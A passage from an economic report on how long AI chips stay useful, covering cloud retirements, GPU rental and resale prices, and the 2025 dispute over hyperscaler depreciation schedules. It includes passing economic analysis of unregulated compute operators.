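Even replacing chips on schedule would not keep a cluster at the frontier on a constant budget. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, which comes to a factor of about 530 over 3.9 years. Computation per dollar grows 49 percent a year, so the same money buys less than five times as much over that period. Developers made up the rest by spending far more and training for longer. An operator outside regulation that wants to stay in the top ten needs a budget that grows very quickly, and regularly replacing old chips is only a small part of it.

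### Smaller training runs

Chips can train smaller models for longer. Epoch AI repeated its analysis for all the models it considers notable, of any size, and found lives of up to 6.5 years for designs from the V100 onward. The median was 2.1 years, lower than for frontier models. The wider list includes several unpopular designs that developers used only briefly, so the lower median doesn't mean that smaller developers discard chips sooner.

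A group that wants to train or adapt models of Lucie's size could plan on the ten-year schedule that Léobet and colleagues give for Jean Zay. Its runs would be slower and its electricity bills higher than those of a group with new chips.

### What cloud retirements show

Cloud companies publish the dates on which they stop renting out old chips. The table combines notices from Microsoft and Google Cloud.

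| Chip and release year | Microsoft's cloud | Google's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| K80, 2014 | September 2023 | May 2024 |
| P100, 2016 | September 2023 | September 2026 |
| V100, 2017 | September 2025, later in some regions | none listed |
| T4, 2018 | – | due August 2027 |

These chips lasted between seven and ten years from release. Microsoft had planned to drop the K80 a year earlier than it did, but extended the date after hearing from customers, according to its *Migrate your NC and NC_Promo series virtual machines by September 6, 2023*. Microsoft lets customers in one Chinese region keep using the V100 until June 2027. Amazon has rented out V100s since October 2017, when AWSInsider's *With P3 Instances, AWS Pushes Bounds of GPU Computing* (2017) covered the launch. Cloudera, a data-software company whose customers use Amazon's machines, now warns in its *Deprecation Notices* that Amazon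 is phasing out one type of V100 server.

A retirement date is when the last customer had to leave, and a company may have removed most of its chips well before then. Companies also retire chips for different reasons. Microsoft explained its 2023 retirements partly by the large gains in newer GPUs, which fits the replacement rule, but it also wanted to keep its service reliable. Google Cloud tied the K80's end to Nvidia's decision to stop supporting the chip.

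Loss of support affects operators outside regulation differently from commercial clouds. Nvidia's *End of Life Notices* record that the company removed the V100 from the newest version of its enterprise software in May 2026, while an older version still supports it. A cloud with paying customers can't easily offer unsupported machines, but a private operator can keep using the old software for as long as it works. The private operator will miss security fixes, though, and may struggle to run new kinds of model.

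### Why old chips still find work

Inference needs few chips at a time, so an owner can serve more users by adding old ones. *DumpsterCluster* describes an extreme case, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters running on second-hand V100s that cost $60 each. Better software can also make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, according to the research firm Alpine Macro, cited in *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025). The speedup raises Q₀ in the replacement rule at no extra running cost.

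Amin Vahdat, Google's infrastructure chief, has said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are fully utilized. He also said in a16z's *Surviving the AI Sprint*, an interview published by a venture capital firm, that Google was short of power, land and permits. A company limited by power should have replaced chips that old, because newer ones do more computing per watt. Vahdat's remark that users "take whatever they can get" suggests that newer chips were scarce too. The old TPUs may also sit in halls that cannot easily hold new ones. Either way, old chips can be worth running even at a company with ample money if it cannot replace them fast enough.

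Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from September 2026, makes the fullest case for old chips. It combines published speed tests with rental rates to estimate the cost of producing a million tokens with two open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so anyone can run the models on their own hardware. Llama-2-70B is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. The other, gpt-oss-120b, is sparse and uses only 5.1 billion of its roughly 120 billion parameters for each token.

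| Cost per million output tokens, chip fully used | Dense model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.28 | $0.12 |
| H100 | $0.26 | $0.27 |
| H200 | $0.32 | $0.35 |
| B200 | $0.16 | $0.15 |

The A100 is the cheapest chip here for the sparse model, and the B200 is the cheapest by a wide margin for the dense one. The sparse result is less reliable than it looks because the A100 and H100 figures come from tests with different setups. Ornn had no direct measurement of the A100 on the dense model, so it estimated that figure.

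These costs also include rent, so they are a poor test of obsolescence. When a better chip arrives, the owner of an old one can cut its rent until customers come back, so the old chip may look competitive for as long as its rent covers its running costs. For an operator that already owns A100s, only the running cost matters, and it is lower.

Ornn's stronger evidence is that the share of listed A100s being rented rose from 74 to 90 percent between March and September 2026, even though the number on offer grew by 13 percent and the spot price rose by 20 percent. Owners could hardly have rented out more machines at higher prices if customers saw the chip as obsolete. Ornn acknowledges that it has not shown that open-weight models caused this demand, and a general chip shortage would have had the same effect.

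Ornn also estimates that a five-year A100 contract would be priced at 80 percent of the one-month rate, although the design would be more than eleven years old by the end of the contract. Nobody has to trade at that estimate. Ornn sells data on the price of computing power, including forward prices like this one, so it has a commercial interest in a long-lived market for old chips.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. New chips seem to be improving faster at this work than their arithmetic speed suggests, which could make old ones obsolete sooner for agents than for simpler tasks. This trend runs against the conclusion of Ornn, which expects agents to run on whatever hardware is cheapest.

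### Which uses fit three to five years

The claim fits frontier training well, because an operator that wants to compete with the largest developers has to move to new chips about every four years, and sooner if it buys late. It also fits commercial sites that are short of power and can buy new chips freely, since they earn more by replacing an H100 after four years than by keeping it.

It does not fit inference or smaller training runs at a site with affordable power. For these uses, the retirement dates and the A100's current rental market suggest a useful life of seven to ten years, and the worked example suggests a little less. A group that wants to run an existing model for its own use, or train modest ones, therefore has no pressing reason to replace its hardware within five years.

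## What rental and resale prices show about value over time

Market prices are another check on how long an accelerator stays useful. Rental rates for Nvidia's older chips fell steeply until late 2025 and rose for most of 2026. In late November 2026, long-term contracts for the newest chips suddenly became cheaper.

### From rent to value

A chip is worth the rents it will still earn, less the cost of running it. Later years count for less because the owner has to wait for the money. Economists call the result a present value:

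V = Σ (8,760 · uₜ · pₜ − cₜ) / (1 + i)^t + S / (1 + i)^T, summed over years t = 1 to T

Here pₜ is the rental rate in year t, uₜ is the share of the year's 8,760 hours that the chip is rented, cₜ is the yearly running cost and i is the cost of capital. T is the last year in which the rent covers the running cost, and S is what the chip then sells for. Economic depreciation is the fall in V from one year to the next, so it depends on the rents people expect as well as the chip's age.

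The table applies the formula to an H100 with up to five years left and no resale value at the end. It assumes that customers rent the chip 70 percent of the time, that running it costs $2,000 a year (about twice the electricity bill in the replacement example) and that the cost of capital is 10 percent. The two starting rents are close to market rates in December 2025 and September 2026.

| Rent in the first year | Value if rents fall 20% a year | Value if rents fall 40% a year |
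|---|---|---|
| $2.10 an hour | $26,600 | $17,100 |
| $3.28 an hour | $45,800 | $30,700 |

The higher starting rent adds $19,200 to the chip's value if rents then fall 20 percent a year. If the shortage lasts only one year and rents drop back to the lower path, the higher rent adds $6,600. An owner can therefore infer little about a chip's value from a high rent today unless they can lock it in or have reason to expect it to last.

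### Why quoted rates differ

Published rental rates for the same chip can differ by a quarter or more. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The advertised figure came from 36 listings by 34 providers, each counted equally however much the provider rented out. The index gives more weight to large deals, which often come with discounts.

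Contract length makes a bigger difference. A spot or on-demand customer can leave at any time, so the owner charges more to cover idle hours. A customer who signs for five years removes that risk and pays one rate over a period when both sides expect rents to fall. The table shows Ornn's estimates of contract rates in August and September 2026, as a share of the one-month rate for the same chip. The last column shows the rate for years four and five implied by the gap between the three- and five-year contracts.

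| Chip | One year | Three years | Five years | Years four and five alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 93% | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| H100 | 86% | 68% | 60% | 47% |
| H200 | 80% | 51% | 44% | 33% |
| B200 | 98% | 69% | 54% | 31% |
| B300 | 81% | 61% | 54% | 43% |

On these estimates, a B200 will rent for less than a third of its current one-month rate in its fourth and fifth years of rental, while the A100's rate will fall much less, perhaps because the release of several newer generations has already lowered it.

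Signed contracts show a similar gap. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared yearly revenue per megawatt of data-center power. CoreWeave earned about $40 million on contracts of three to six months, while IREN, which also rents out Nvidia chips, earned over $20 million on three-year contracts. Five-year contracts earned $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Some of the gap may be due to when each contract was signed. Construction costs spread over five years were $8.6 million to $11.4 million, so the lowest-paying five-year contract did little more than cover the cost of the site.

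### Rental rates from 2023 to 2026

The H100 rented for more than $8 an hour at its peak in 2023. Princeton CITP reported that the rate had dropped to $2.10 by December 2025, on an index from the data firm Silicon Data. Obsolescence probably explains only part of that fall, since buyers had few better alternatives until the second half of 2024. Supply catching up with demand presumably explains the rest.

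Rents then recovered. Ornn's H100 rate rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a report for the South Korean site iNews24. Companies that could not get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips were turning to the H100. Ornn's B200 rate also rose, from $6.38 in early September to $8.92 in early December, according to *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) by 中财网, a Chinese financial news site.

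| Chip | Silicon Data, December 17, 2025 | Ornn, September 7, 2026 | Ornn, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.35 | – | – |
| H100 | $2.10 | $3.28 | – |
| H200 | – | $4.56 | – |
| B200 | – | $6.75 | $8.92 |

The H100's apparent 56 percent rise is only approximate because it comes from comparing two different indexes. The September reading may also reflect a brief spike, since the rate had been in the mid-$2 range earlier in the same month-long period. It is clearer that rental rates rose than by how much, because Ornn's A100 rate also rose between March and September, and EconoTimes' index of completed H100 rentals gained 4.6 percent in the month to mid-October.

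### Scarcity and obsolescence

Obsolescence lowers an old chip's value relative to a new one. Scarcity can raise the value of both. The rent on an old chip combines the two effects:

rent on old chip = (old rent ÷ new rent) × rent on new chip

The ratio in brackets falls as the old chip becomes obsolete, while the rent on the new chip rises when chips are scarce. Suppose a new chip rents for $6 an hour and an old one for half that, $3. Two years later, the old chip rents for only 40 percent as much as the new one, but a shortage has pushed the new chip's rent to $9. The old chip now rents for $3.60, which is more than before even though the chip is more obsolete.

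Rents for the A100, H100 and B200 all rose in 2026, which obsolescence alone could not have caused. In September, the H100 rented for 49 percent of the B200's rate and the H200 for 68 percent. Tracking these ratios over several years on one index would measure obsolescence far better than tracking the H100's rent alone.

However, rents don't closely follow arithmetic speed. In December 2025, renting an A100 cost 64 percent as much as renting an H100, although it takes about three A100s to match one H100's peak speed. The older chip was therefore roughly twice as expensive per unit of computation. Presumably, many customers need one chip with enough memory for a small job and gain little from an H100's extra speed.

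### The fall in late November 2026

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" after years of seemingly unlimited demand. Multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 percent within weeks, according to a summary of that report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The summary attributed this to a new US export rule that had left more chips on the American market, and to higher borrowing costs and data center construction delays that had weakened demand.

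Individual deals also showed lower prices. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX, which rents out a large fleet of Nvidia chips, had cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them to others for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate. The chief executive of Featherless AI, a company that hosts AI models, said he had leased B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20 percent below October's average. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* said some startups might have committed to too many servers.

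Spot rates fell less, with Ornn's B200 rate dropping 8.8 percent between November 8 and 24. In a separate price series, reported in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), the B200 rose to $9.52 in the week to November 28, and the H100 and H200 rose too. By December 4, 中财网 described spot rents as stable after a one-off dip, with Ornn's B200 rate still 40 percent above its level three months earlier. Elon Musk confirmed SpaceX's price cut but said rents for large training clusters were still rising.

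The drop in long-contract prices matters more for a chip's value, because it reflects what people expect the chip to earn later. On Ornn's August estimates, the five-year rate for a B200 was 54 percent of the one-month rate. If the five-year rate then fell by 30 percent while one-month and one-year rates held steady, the expected rent for years two to five would have fallen by nearly half.

Supply forecasts make such a fall plausible. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate from June that makers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. If data-center construction falls behind, many of these chips may sit idle in warehouses and earn no rent.

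The companies that rent the chips also look financially strained. Phillips (2026) argues in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that AI companies are paying more for computing power while charging customers less for its output. By Parekh's figures, B200 rents rose 48 percent after late August while Anthropic's token prices fell 49 percent. A company facing both changes would have to produce almost three times as many tokens per GPU-hour to keep rent at the same share of revenue. Better software and more efficient models may provide some of that gain, but if they don't, rents will probably have to fall.

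These figures cover only a few weeks. They are consistent with either the start of a glut or a brief surplus caused by the export rule.

### Second-hand prices

Resale prices look much worse for old chips than rents do. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), the team behind *DumpsterCluster*, tracked eBay listings and found that by March 2026 a V100 with 16 GB of memory sold for $60, down from $10,000 at launch. An A100 with 40 GB sold for $1,900, down from $12,000. The team had paid $215 for a V100 in May 2024 and $170 two months later. They fitted the following curve to the prices of each chip:

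P(t) = P₀ · e^(−(t/τ)^β)

P₀ is the launch price, t is the time since release in months, τ sets how quickly the price falls, and β determines whether the decline speeds up or slows down. The estimates are τ = 48.3 and β = 2.43 for the V100, and τ = 61.7 and β = 4.66 for the A100. Because both β values are above 1, each chip loses value at an increasing rate as it ages.

On these curves, the V100 had lost about 63 percent of its launch price after four years and the A100 about 27 percent. Both figures are well below the 85 to 90 percent that Gil Luria warned of for chips three to four years old. The H100 also lost less value than he expected. When the design was three and a half years old, Cao and colleagues listed a second-hand H100 at $18,500, about 44 percent below the chip's 2023 price in *CEO-DC*.

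The curves are a poor guide to future prices, though. The A100's curve predicts a price of about $10 in March 2028, less than the V100 sold for at the same age. Cao and colleagues had no bulk prices from the years when the largest data centers were still using the chips, so they based the curves only on later listings. CoreWeave has also signed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, which would be hard to reconcile with the chip being nearly worthless in 2028.

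At December 2025 rents, an A100 would earn back its $1,900 second-hand price in about two months of continuous use. Yet the market was not handing out free money, because rental and resale prices measure different things:

- **What the customer gets.** A renter gets a working machine with power, cooling, a network and someone to fix it. A buyer on eBay gets a part. The 128 V100s in DumpsterCluster would cost $7,680 at March 2026 prices, but the complete system would cost about $22,000. The V100s also needed special circuit boards to connect them.
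- **Which years the price covers.** A spot rent reflects demand today, while a resale price includes the buyer's guess about every later year. The two can move in opposite directions if people expect a shortage to end.
- **Which version is for sale.** Cao and colleagues list another second-hand A100 at $5,800, three times their eBay figure. It may be the version with 80 GB of memory, which can hold larger models.
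- **When sellers appear.** Large data centers retire chips in batches, and a batch can swamp a small market of buyers with suitable servers.

The eBay resale data also stops in March 2026, before the sharp rise in rents that summer, so it doesn't show whether resale prices recovered as well.

### Princeton's case against the second-hand market

In December 2025 Kshirsagar made the fullest argument that demand for old chips was weak, in response to Nvidia's claim that old chips find new buyers. He argued that Nvidia's claim supports a useful life of five or six years only if there are enough buyers for old chips, new chips don't flood the market, and rental prices show strong demand for old ones. He thought the evidence was against all three.

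He argued that the market for second-hand equipment was far smaller than Nvidia's data-center sales, which exceeded $115 billion a year. Most businesses rent AI services from the largest clouds instead of running their own hardware, and a used H100 is useless to a buyer without power, cooling and expertise. This is a strong argument about resale, and the V100's $60 price supports it. But it matters less for an owner who rents the chips out, because the customers don't need their own data centers. Ornn's A100 figures showed that demand from such customers grew in 2026.

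Kshirsagar compared the arrival of new chips to Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25 to 30 percent of their value a year. He expected Blackwell to make the H100 uneconomical at any rent in data centers short of power. Blackwell arrived in large numbers in 2026, but H100 rents rose because a chip shortage outweighed the effect he described, without refuting it. The year 2027, when more than 23 million chips are due, may be a fairer test of his argument. The 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is giving up will be an early test, since they need a new customer while newer chips are becoming easier to rent.

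The weakest part of the case was his claim that H100 and A100 rents had collapsed to running costs plus a small margin. At the electricity prices used in the replacement example, an H100 costs about 11 cents an hour to power and cool, and an A100 about 6 cents. Their rents at the time were roughly twenty times as high. Repairs, staff, space and idle hours add to the bill, but they would have to cost many times more than electricity to use up most of the rent. The rents may still have been too low to recover what owners had paid for the chips, but that gives no reason to switch them off.

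### What a shortage means for an owner

A shortage raises both the value of the chips an owner already has and the cost of replacing them. Suppose the owner of a cluster of 10,000 H100s refreshes it at the example price of $400 million. At $18,500 each, the old chips would bring in $185 million, assuming selling so many at once didn't depress the price. The table shows the net cost of the refresh if second-hand and new prices move together.

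| Market | Owner who sells the old chips | Owner who cannot sell |
|---|---|---|
| Original prices | $215 million | $400 million |
| Shortage, both prices up 20% | $258 million | $480 million |
| Glut, both prices down 30% | $151 million | $280 million |

The shortage adds $43 million to the costs of an owner who can sell its used chips and $80 million to those of an owner who can't. A concealed operator probably can't sell its chips, and it can't easily rent them out either. An operator in a permissive state with open links to customers could rent out its chips. If it rented out 10,000 H100s for 70 percent of the hours in a year, the rise in the hourly price per chip from $2.10 to $3.28 would bring in an extra $72 million a year, enough to cover most of the increase in replacement costs.

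A shortage doesn't affect the cash of an operator that uses all its chips itself until it has to buy more. If its work doesn't depend on newer chips, it can keep its H100s running and wait for a glut. An operator that has to buy on the grey market, where export controls also affect the price, might not benefit from lower prices on the open market.

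## The 2025 dispute over depreciation accounting

Most large owners of accelerators keep their chips until they retire them, so their accounts rarely show market prices. Instead, they report a yearly depreciation charge based on how long they expect to use the equipment. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, accused five hyperscalers, the largest data-center operators, of assuming far too long a life for their equipment. The five were Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. If he was right, the companies that know the hardware best were hiding how soon they would have to replace it.

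### One chip on three schedules

Microsoft and Alphabet both use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year:

yearly charge = (cost − residual value) ÷ accounting life

Residual value is what the owner expects to get for an accelerator at the end of its useful life. The table shows a $40,000 accelerator with no residual value.

| | 3 years | 5 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
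| Yearly charge | $13,333 | $8,000 | $6,667 |
| Book value after one year | $26,667 | $32,000 | $33,333 |
| Book value after three years | $0 | $16,000 | $20,000 |
| Book value after five years | $0 | $0 | $6,667 |
| Total charged | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The owner pays $40,000 at the start whichever depreciation schedule it uses. Depreciating over six years instead of three raises reported profit by $6,667 a year for the first three years and lowers it by $6,667 a year for the next three.

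A three-year and a six-year schedule can produce the same annual depreciation if they assume different residual values. An owner that plans to sell a $40,000 chip for $20,000 after three years records $6,667 a year, the same as one that plans to keep it for six years and expects it to be worth nothing at the end.

An owner can also revise the estimated life of a chip it already has. Parker explains in *The Useful Life Question* that US rules treat this as a change of estimate, which affects the current year and later ones but not past accounts. If an owner cuts the life from six years to five when the chip is two years old, the remaining book value of $26,667 is spread over three years, and the annual charge rises to $8,889. That is more than the $8,000 a year under a five-year schedule from the start, because the last three years have to make up for lower charges in the first two.

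A write-down lowers the book value at once. Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia University, describes the US test for a write-down in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026). The owner adds up the cash it expects from using the chip and then disposing of it, without discounting later years. If the total is below the book value, the owner writes the chip down to what a buyer would pay.

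After three years on the six-year schedule, the same chip has a book value of $20,000. If a buyer would pay $12,000 for it, an owner that expects it to bring in another $15,000 has to write off $8,000, while an owner that expects $21,000 writes off nothing. Companies also usually test groups of assets together, so high earnings from some assets can prevent a write-off on others. A chip's book value can therefore stay well above its market price for years without breaking any rule.

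### How the hyperscalers changed their schedules

The hyperscalers lengthened the accounting lives of their servers from what was commonly three or four years to five or six, according to Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026), published on the financial reporting site The Footnotes Analyst. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) dates Amazon's first extension to January 2020. The table also includes two smaller companies that rent out accelerators, CoreWeave and Amsterdam-based Nebius.

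| Company | Changes to server lives since 2020 | Latest position | First-year effect of the latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 to 4 years (January 2020), 4 to 5 (January 2022), 5 to 6 (January 2024), 6 to 5 for some equipment (January 2025) | 5 to 6 years, end of 2025 | $1.4 billion more depreciation |
| Microsoft | 3 to 4 (July 2020), 4 to 6 (July 2022) | 2 to 6 years, June 2026 | $3.7 billion more operating income (forecast) |
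| Alphabet | 3 to 4 (January 2021), 4 to 6 (January 2023) | about 6 years, June 2026 | $3.9 billion less depreciation |
| Meta | 4 to 5 (by 2024), 5 to 5.5 (January 2025) | 5.5 years, 2025 | $2.9 billion less depreciation |
| Oracle | lengthened to 6 | 6 years | – |
| CoreWeave | lengthened to 6 (2023) | 6 years, 2025 | – |
| Nebius | – | 4 years, 2025 | – |

Oracle's figure is the least certain of the hyperscalers' because Parker took it from press summaries. Alphabet lists its six-year server life in *FAQs and General Information* and reported no change to server lives in its second-quarter 2026 accounts (Alphabet, 2026). Microsoft kept its range of two to six years in its annual report to June 2026.

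These lives mostly cover whole categories of servers and network equipment. None of the hyperscalers publishes a separate life for accelerators, so a six-year average could include AI servers that the owner expects to retire sooner.

To justify its 2022 extension, Microsoft pointed to software that let it run its equipment more efficiently and to advances in technology, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was still making a similar case in November 2026, saying that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

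In January 2025, Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own estimate. Amazon cited the faster pace of technology, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning." It had also decided to retire some equipment early, which cost it about $920 million in accelerated depreciation and related charges in the last quarter of 2024. Accelerated depreciation brings forward costs that a company had planned to charge in later years.

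Amazon expected the shorter life to reduce its 2025 operating income by about $0.7 billion, counting only equipment it already owned. With equipment bought during the year included, the extra depreciation came to $1.4 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. The extension from five years to six had saved the company $3.2 billion in 2024.

Meta lengthened the depreciation schedule for much of its server and network hardware to 5.5 years. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* puts the resulting increase in 2025 net income at $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share.

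Parker considers this split the most telling fact in the dispute. In his view, two companies with similar hardware reached opposite conclusions within weeks because the estimate is flexible. But the changes brought their schedules closer together. Before January 2025, Amazon depreciated its servers over six years and Meta over five. Afterwards, Amazon used five to six years and Meta five and a half.

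Amazon's cut to the estimated useful life of its equipment is still the clearest statement from a hyperscaler that AI is shortening hardware life. Amazon reduced the estimate from six years to five, and only for some of the equipment.

### Burry's case

Burry began posting his accusation on X in November 2025. His argument has four steps.

1. Nvidia's chips and servers have a product cycle of two to three years.
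2. The equipment therefore has an economic life of about two to three years.
3. The hyperscalers nevertheless lengthened their accounting lives to as much as six.
4. Their depreciation is therefore too low and their profits are too high.

He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era." He estimated that the five companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that Oracle's 2028 earnings would be overstated by 26.9 percent and Meta's by 20.8 percent as a result. Parker declined to endorse these figures without a model that links each year's hardware purchases to each company's depreciation schedule.

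A rough check suggests that the $176 billion is not too high if the shorter useful life is right. After three years, an owner has charged half of a chip's cost on a six-year schedule and all of it on a three-year schedule. For hardware worth $352 billion at the start of 2026, the two schedules would differ by $176 billion by the end of 2028.

The hyperscalers are buying more than that. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts planned 2026 capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $720 to $740 billion. Microsoft (2026) said on its July earnings call that roughly two thirds of its quarterly capital spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors and GPUs. If the share were the same at all four companies, they would spend nearly $490 billion on short-lived assets in 2026.

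The second step is weak because releasing a new product every two or three years doesn't end the old one's economic life. At the electricity and hardware prices in the replacement example, keeping an H100 running was still much cheaper than replacing it with a newer chip, and A100s still had customers six years after launch.

The analyst Brightman, as reported by Fortune (2026), reaches a similar figure of about three years using a different argument. Brightman counts an asset as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its operating costs, the cost of capital and a yearly share of its purchase price. This is a reasonable way to judge whether buying the chip was a good investment, but the wrong way to decide whether to keep running it, because the purchase price no longer matters once the chip has been bought. A chip that fails Brightman's test in its fourth year can still be worth running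 in its eighth.

Burry also had money at stake. His firm, Scion Asset Management, disclosed that at the end of September 2025 it held put options, which gain value when a share price falls, on about $187 million of Nvidia shares and $912 million of shares in Palantir, a data analytics company. Roytburg (2025), in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*, added these up to a $1 billion bet. However, such filings give the value of the shares covered, and the options themselves normally cost far less. The filing included no strike prices or expiry dates, so outsiders couldn't tell what Burry still held when he posted.

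### Nvidia's memo and Burry's answer

Nvidia replied in a memo to Wall Street analysts later that month. It mainly argued that customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they have seen them last and stay in use that long, according to National Law Review, which cites CNBC.

The memo's argument is partly circular because it relies on those customers' depreciation schedules, which Burry disputes. The observed use is better evidence, and Google's old TPUs and the retirement dates of cloud GPUs support it. Nvidia also has an interest in the answer, because longer-lasting chips are easier to sell at a high price.

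Burry argued that the use of old chips does not prove their value, because a fully booked chip may earn very little and accounting rules tie useful life to economic benefit. Airlines keep old planes for the Thanksgiving rush, he wrote, but make only marginal profits on them. He also expected the value of old chips to vanish once the shortage of new ones ended.

He has a point about shortages. High demand for an H100 in 2026 is poor evidence of what it will earn in 2028. The fall in long-term rents in late November 2026 may be an early sign of the change he predicted. But old chips have so far earned much more than a marginal profit over their running costs, even at the low rents of December 2025.

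His airline example also works differently for an owner that can't buy a new plane, because an old aircraft with a thin profit margin still carries passengers. Similarly, an operator outside regulation that wants computation for its own use has little reason to care whether its chips would earn a competitive return on the open market.

### Company-specific lives and mixed parts

Cooper is not persuaded that the hyperscalers' estimates are unreasonable. Under both US rules and the international standards used in most other countries, useful life means the period over which a particular company expects to use an asset. Two companies with different replacement plans can therefore both be right when they assign different lives to the same server. The company that plans to sell early should also set a higher residual value, which narrows the gap between their yearly depreciation charges.

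Cooper adds that managers who are too optimistic about how long equipment will last must later raise depreciation or report a loss when they retire it early, and explain either one to investors. Amazon's $920 million charge is an example of such a loss. Cooper acknowledges that this discipline has limits, because companies may leave disposal losses out of the adjusted profit figures they prefer investors to use.

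He himself is concerned about two features of the rules. US companies apply a change of estimate only to the current and later years, which makes profits hard to compare over time. International standards also require componentisation, or depreciating each major part of an asset over its own life, but US rules don't. The usual example is an aircraft, whose airframe and other major parts can have different lives.

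Suppose that $30,000 of the $40,000 accelerator is for a chip and memory that last four years, and $10,000 is for a chassis, power supply and cables that last eight. With componentisation, the owner charges $8,750 a year for the first four years and $1,250 a year for the next four. Without it, the owner might use the cost-weighted average life of five years and charge $8,000 a year, which is less than the componentised charge in the first four years. Cooper thinks this may be happening with AI infrastructure, so Burry could be right that early depreciation is too low even if nobody has manipulated the estimates.

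### Book value compared with three other values

Rajgopal thinks people in the dispute are confusing three questions: whether a company spreads the cost of its chips over too many years, whether it spends enough to maintain its position, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. Showing that an old chip still works doesn't answer any of them. A company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still have made a bad investment, or replace chips quickly when the old ones are still valuable.

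He also distinguishes four ways to value a chip. Historical cost is the price paid less depreciation so far. Value in use is the present value of the cash the chip will help the company earn. Exit value is what a buyer would pay today, and replacement value is what the same computing capability would cost today.

Earlier figures in this report allow a rough comparison for the H100. The table assumes that a company bought one for $33,000 in early 2023 and still owned it three years later. It uses expected rents as a proxy for value in use.

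| Measure, around early 2026 | Value |
|---|---|
| Book value on a three-year schedule | $0 |
| Book value on a five-year schedule | $13,200 |
| Book value on a six-year schedule | $16,500 |
| Replacement value, using new GB200s | $14,800 |
| Exit value, from a second-hand listing | $18,500 |
| Value in use, at December 2025 rents | $17,100 to $26,600 |

The six-year book value was slightly above the replacement value and below the other two. Under a three-year schedule, at the upper end of Burry's range, the chip's book value would have been zero. Rents were close to their low point in December 2025, so the 2026 shortage does not explain the result.

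The H100 is only one chip model in a fleet, though, and its buyers may have been lucky, since better chips arrived more slowly after its release than they do now. Rajgopal also points out that a chip bought at the peak of a shortage has a higher historical cost than the same chip bought a year later. A six-year schedule could turn out too long for chips bought in 2026 even if it suited those bought in 2023.

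### How growth hides the replacement bill

Investors often use depreciation to estimate maintenance spending, the amount a company must spend to sustain its current business. Rajgopal says this works when technology and prices are stable. Maintenance spending is hard to observe directly in a rapidly growing fleet because few of the chips are old enough to replace.

A hypothetical company buys chips that cost $40,000 each and actually last four years. It buys 1,000 in its first year and doubles its purchases each year until the fourth, then stops growing and buys only replacements.

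| Year | Chips bought | Replacements among them | Cash spent | Depreciation over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | $40 million | $10 million |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0 | $80 million | $30 million |
| 3 | 4,000 | 0 | $160 million | $70 million |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0 | $320 million | $150 million |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $40 million | $150 million |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2,000 | $80 million | $150 million |
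| 7 | 4,000 | 4,000 | $160 million | $150 million |
| 8 | 8,000 | 8,000 | $320 million | $150 million |

The company spends nothing on replacements for four years and $40 million in the fifth, which could make the fleet look cheap to maintain. The bill then doubles every year until it reaches $320 million, although the fleet has not grown. Depreciation of $150 million a year is a much better guide to the average replacement cost.

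With a six-year accounting life, depreciation in the fourth year would be only $100 million. The company would discover its mistake slowly. In the fifth year it would scrap 1,000 chips with a third of their cost still on the books, a loss of about $13 million. By the eighth year the loss would be $107 million. If the company had kept growing, the early losses would have been even smaller relative to its total spending.

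The same effect makes it hard to infer chip life from the hyperscalers' spending. If purchases grow by a factor of G every year and chips last L years, replacements make up this share of each year's purchases:

1 ÷ G^L

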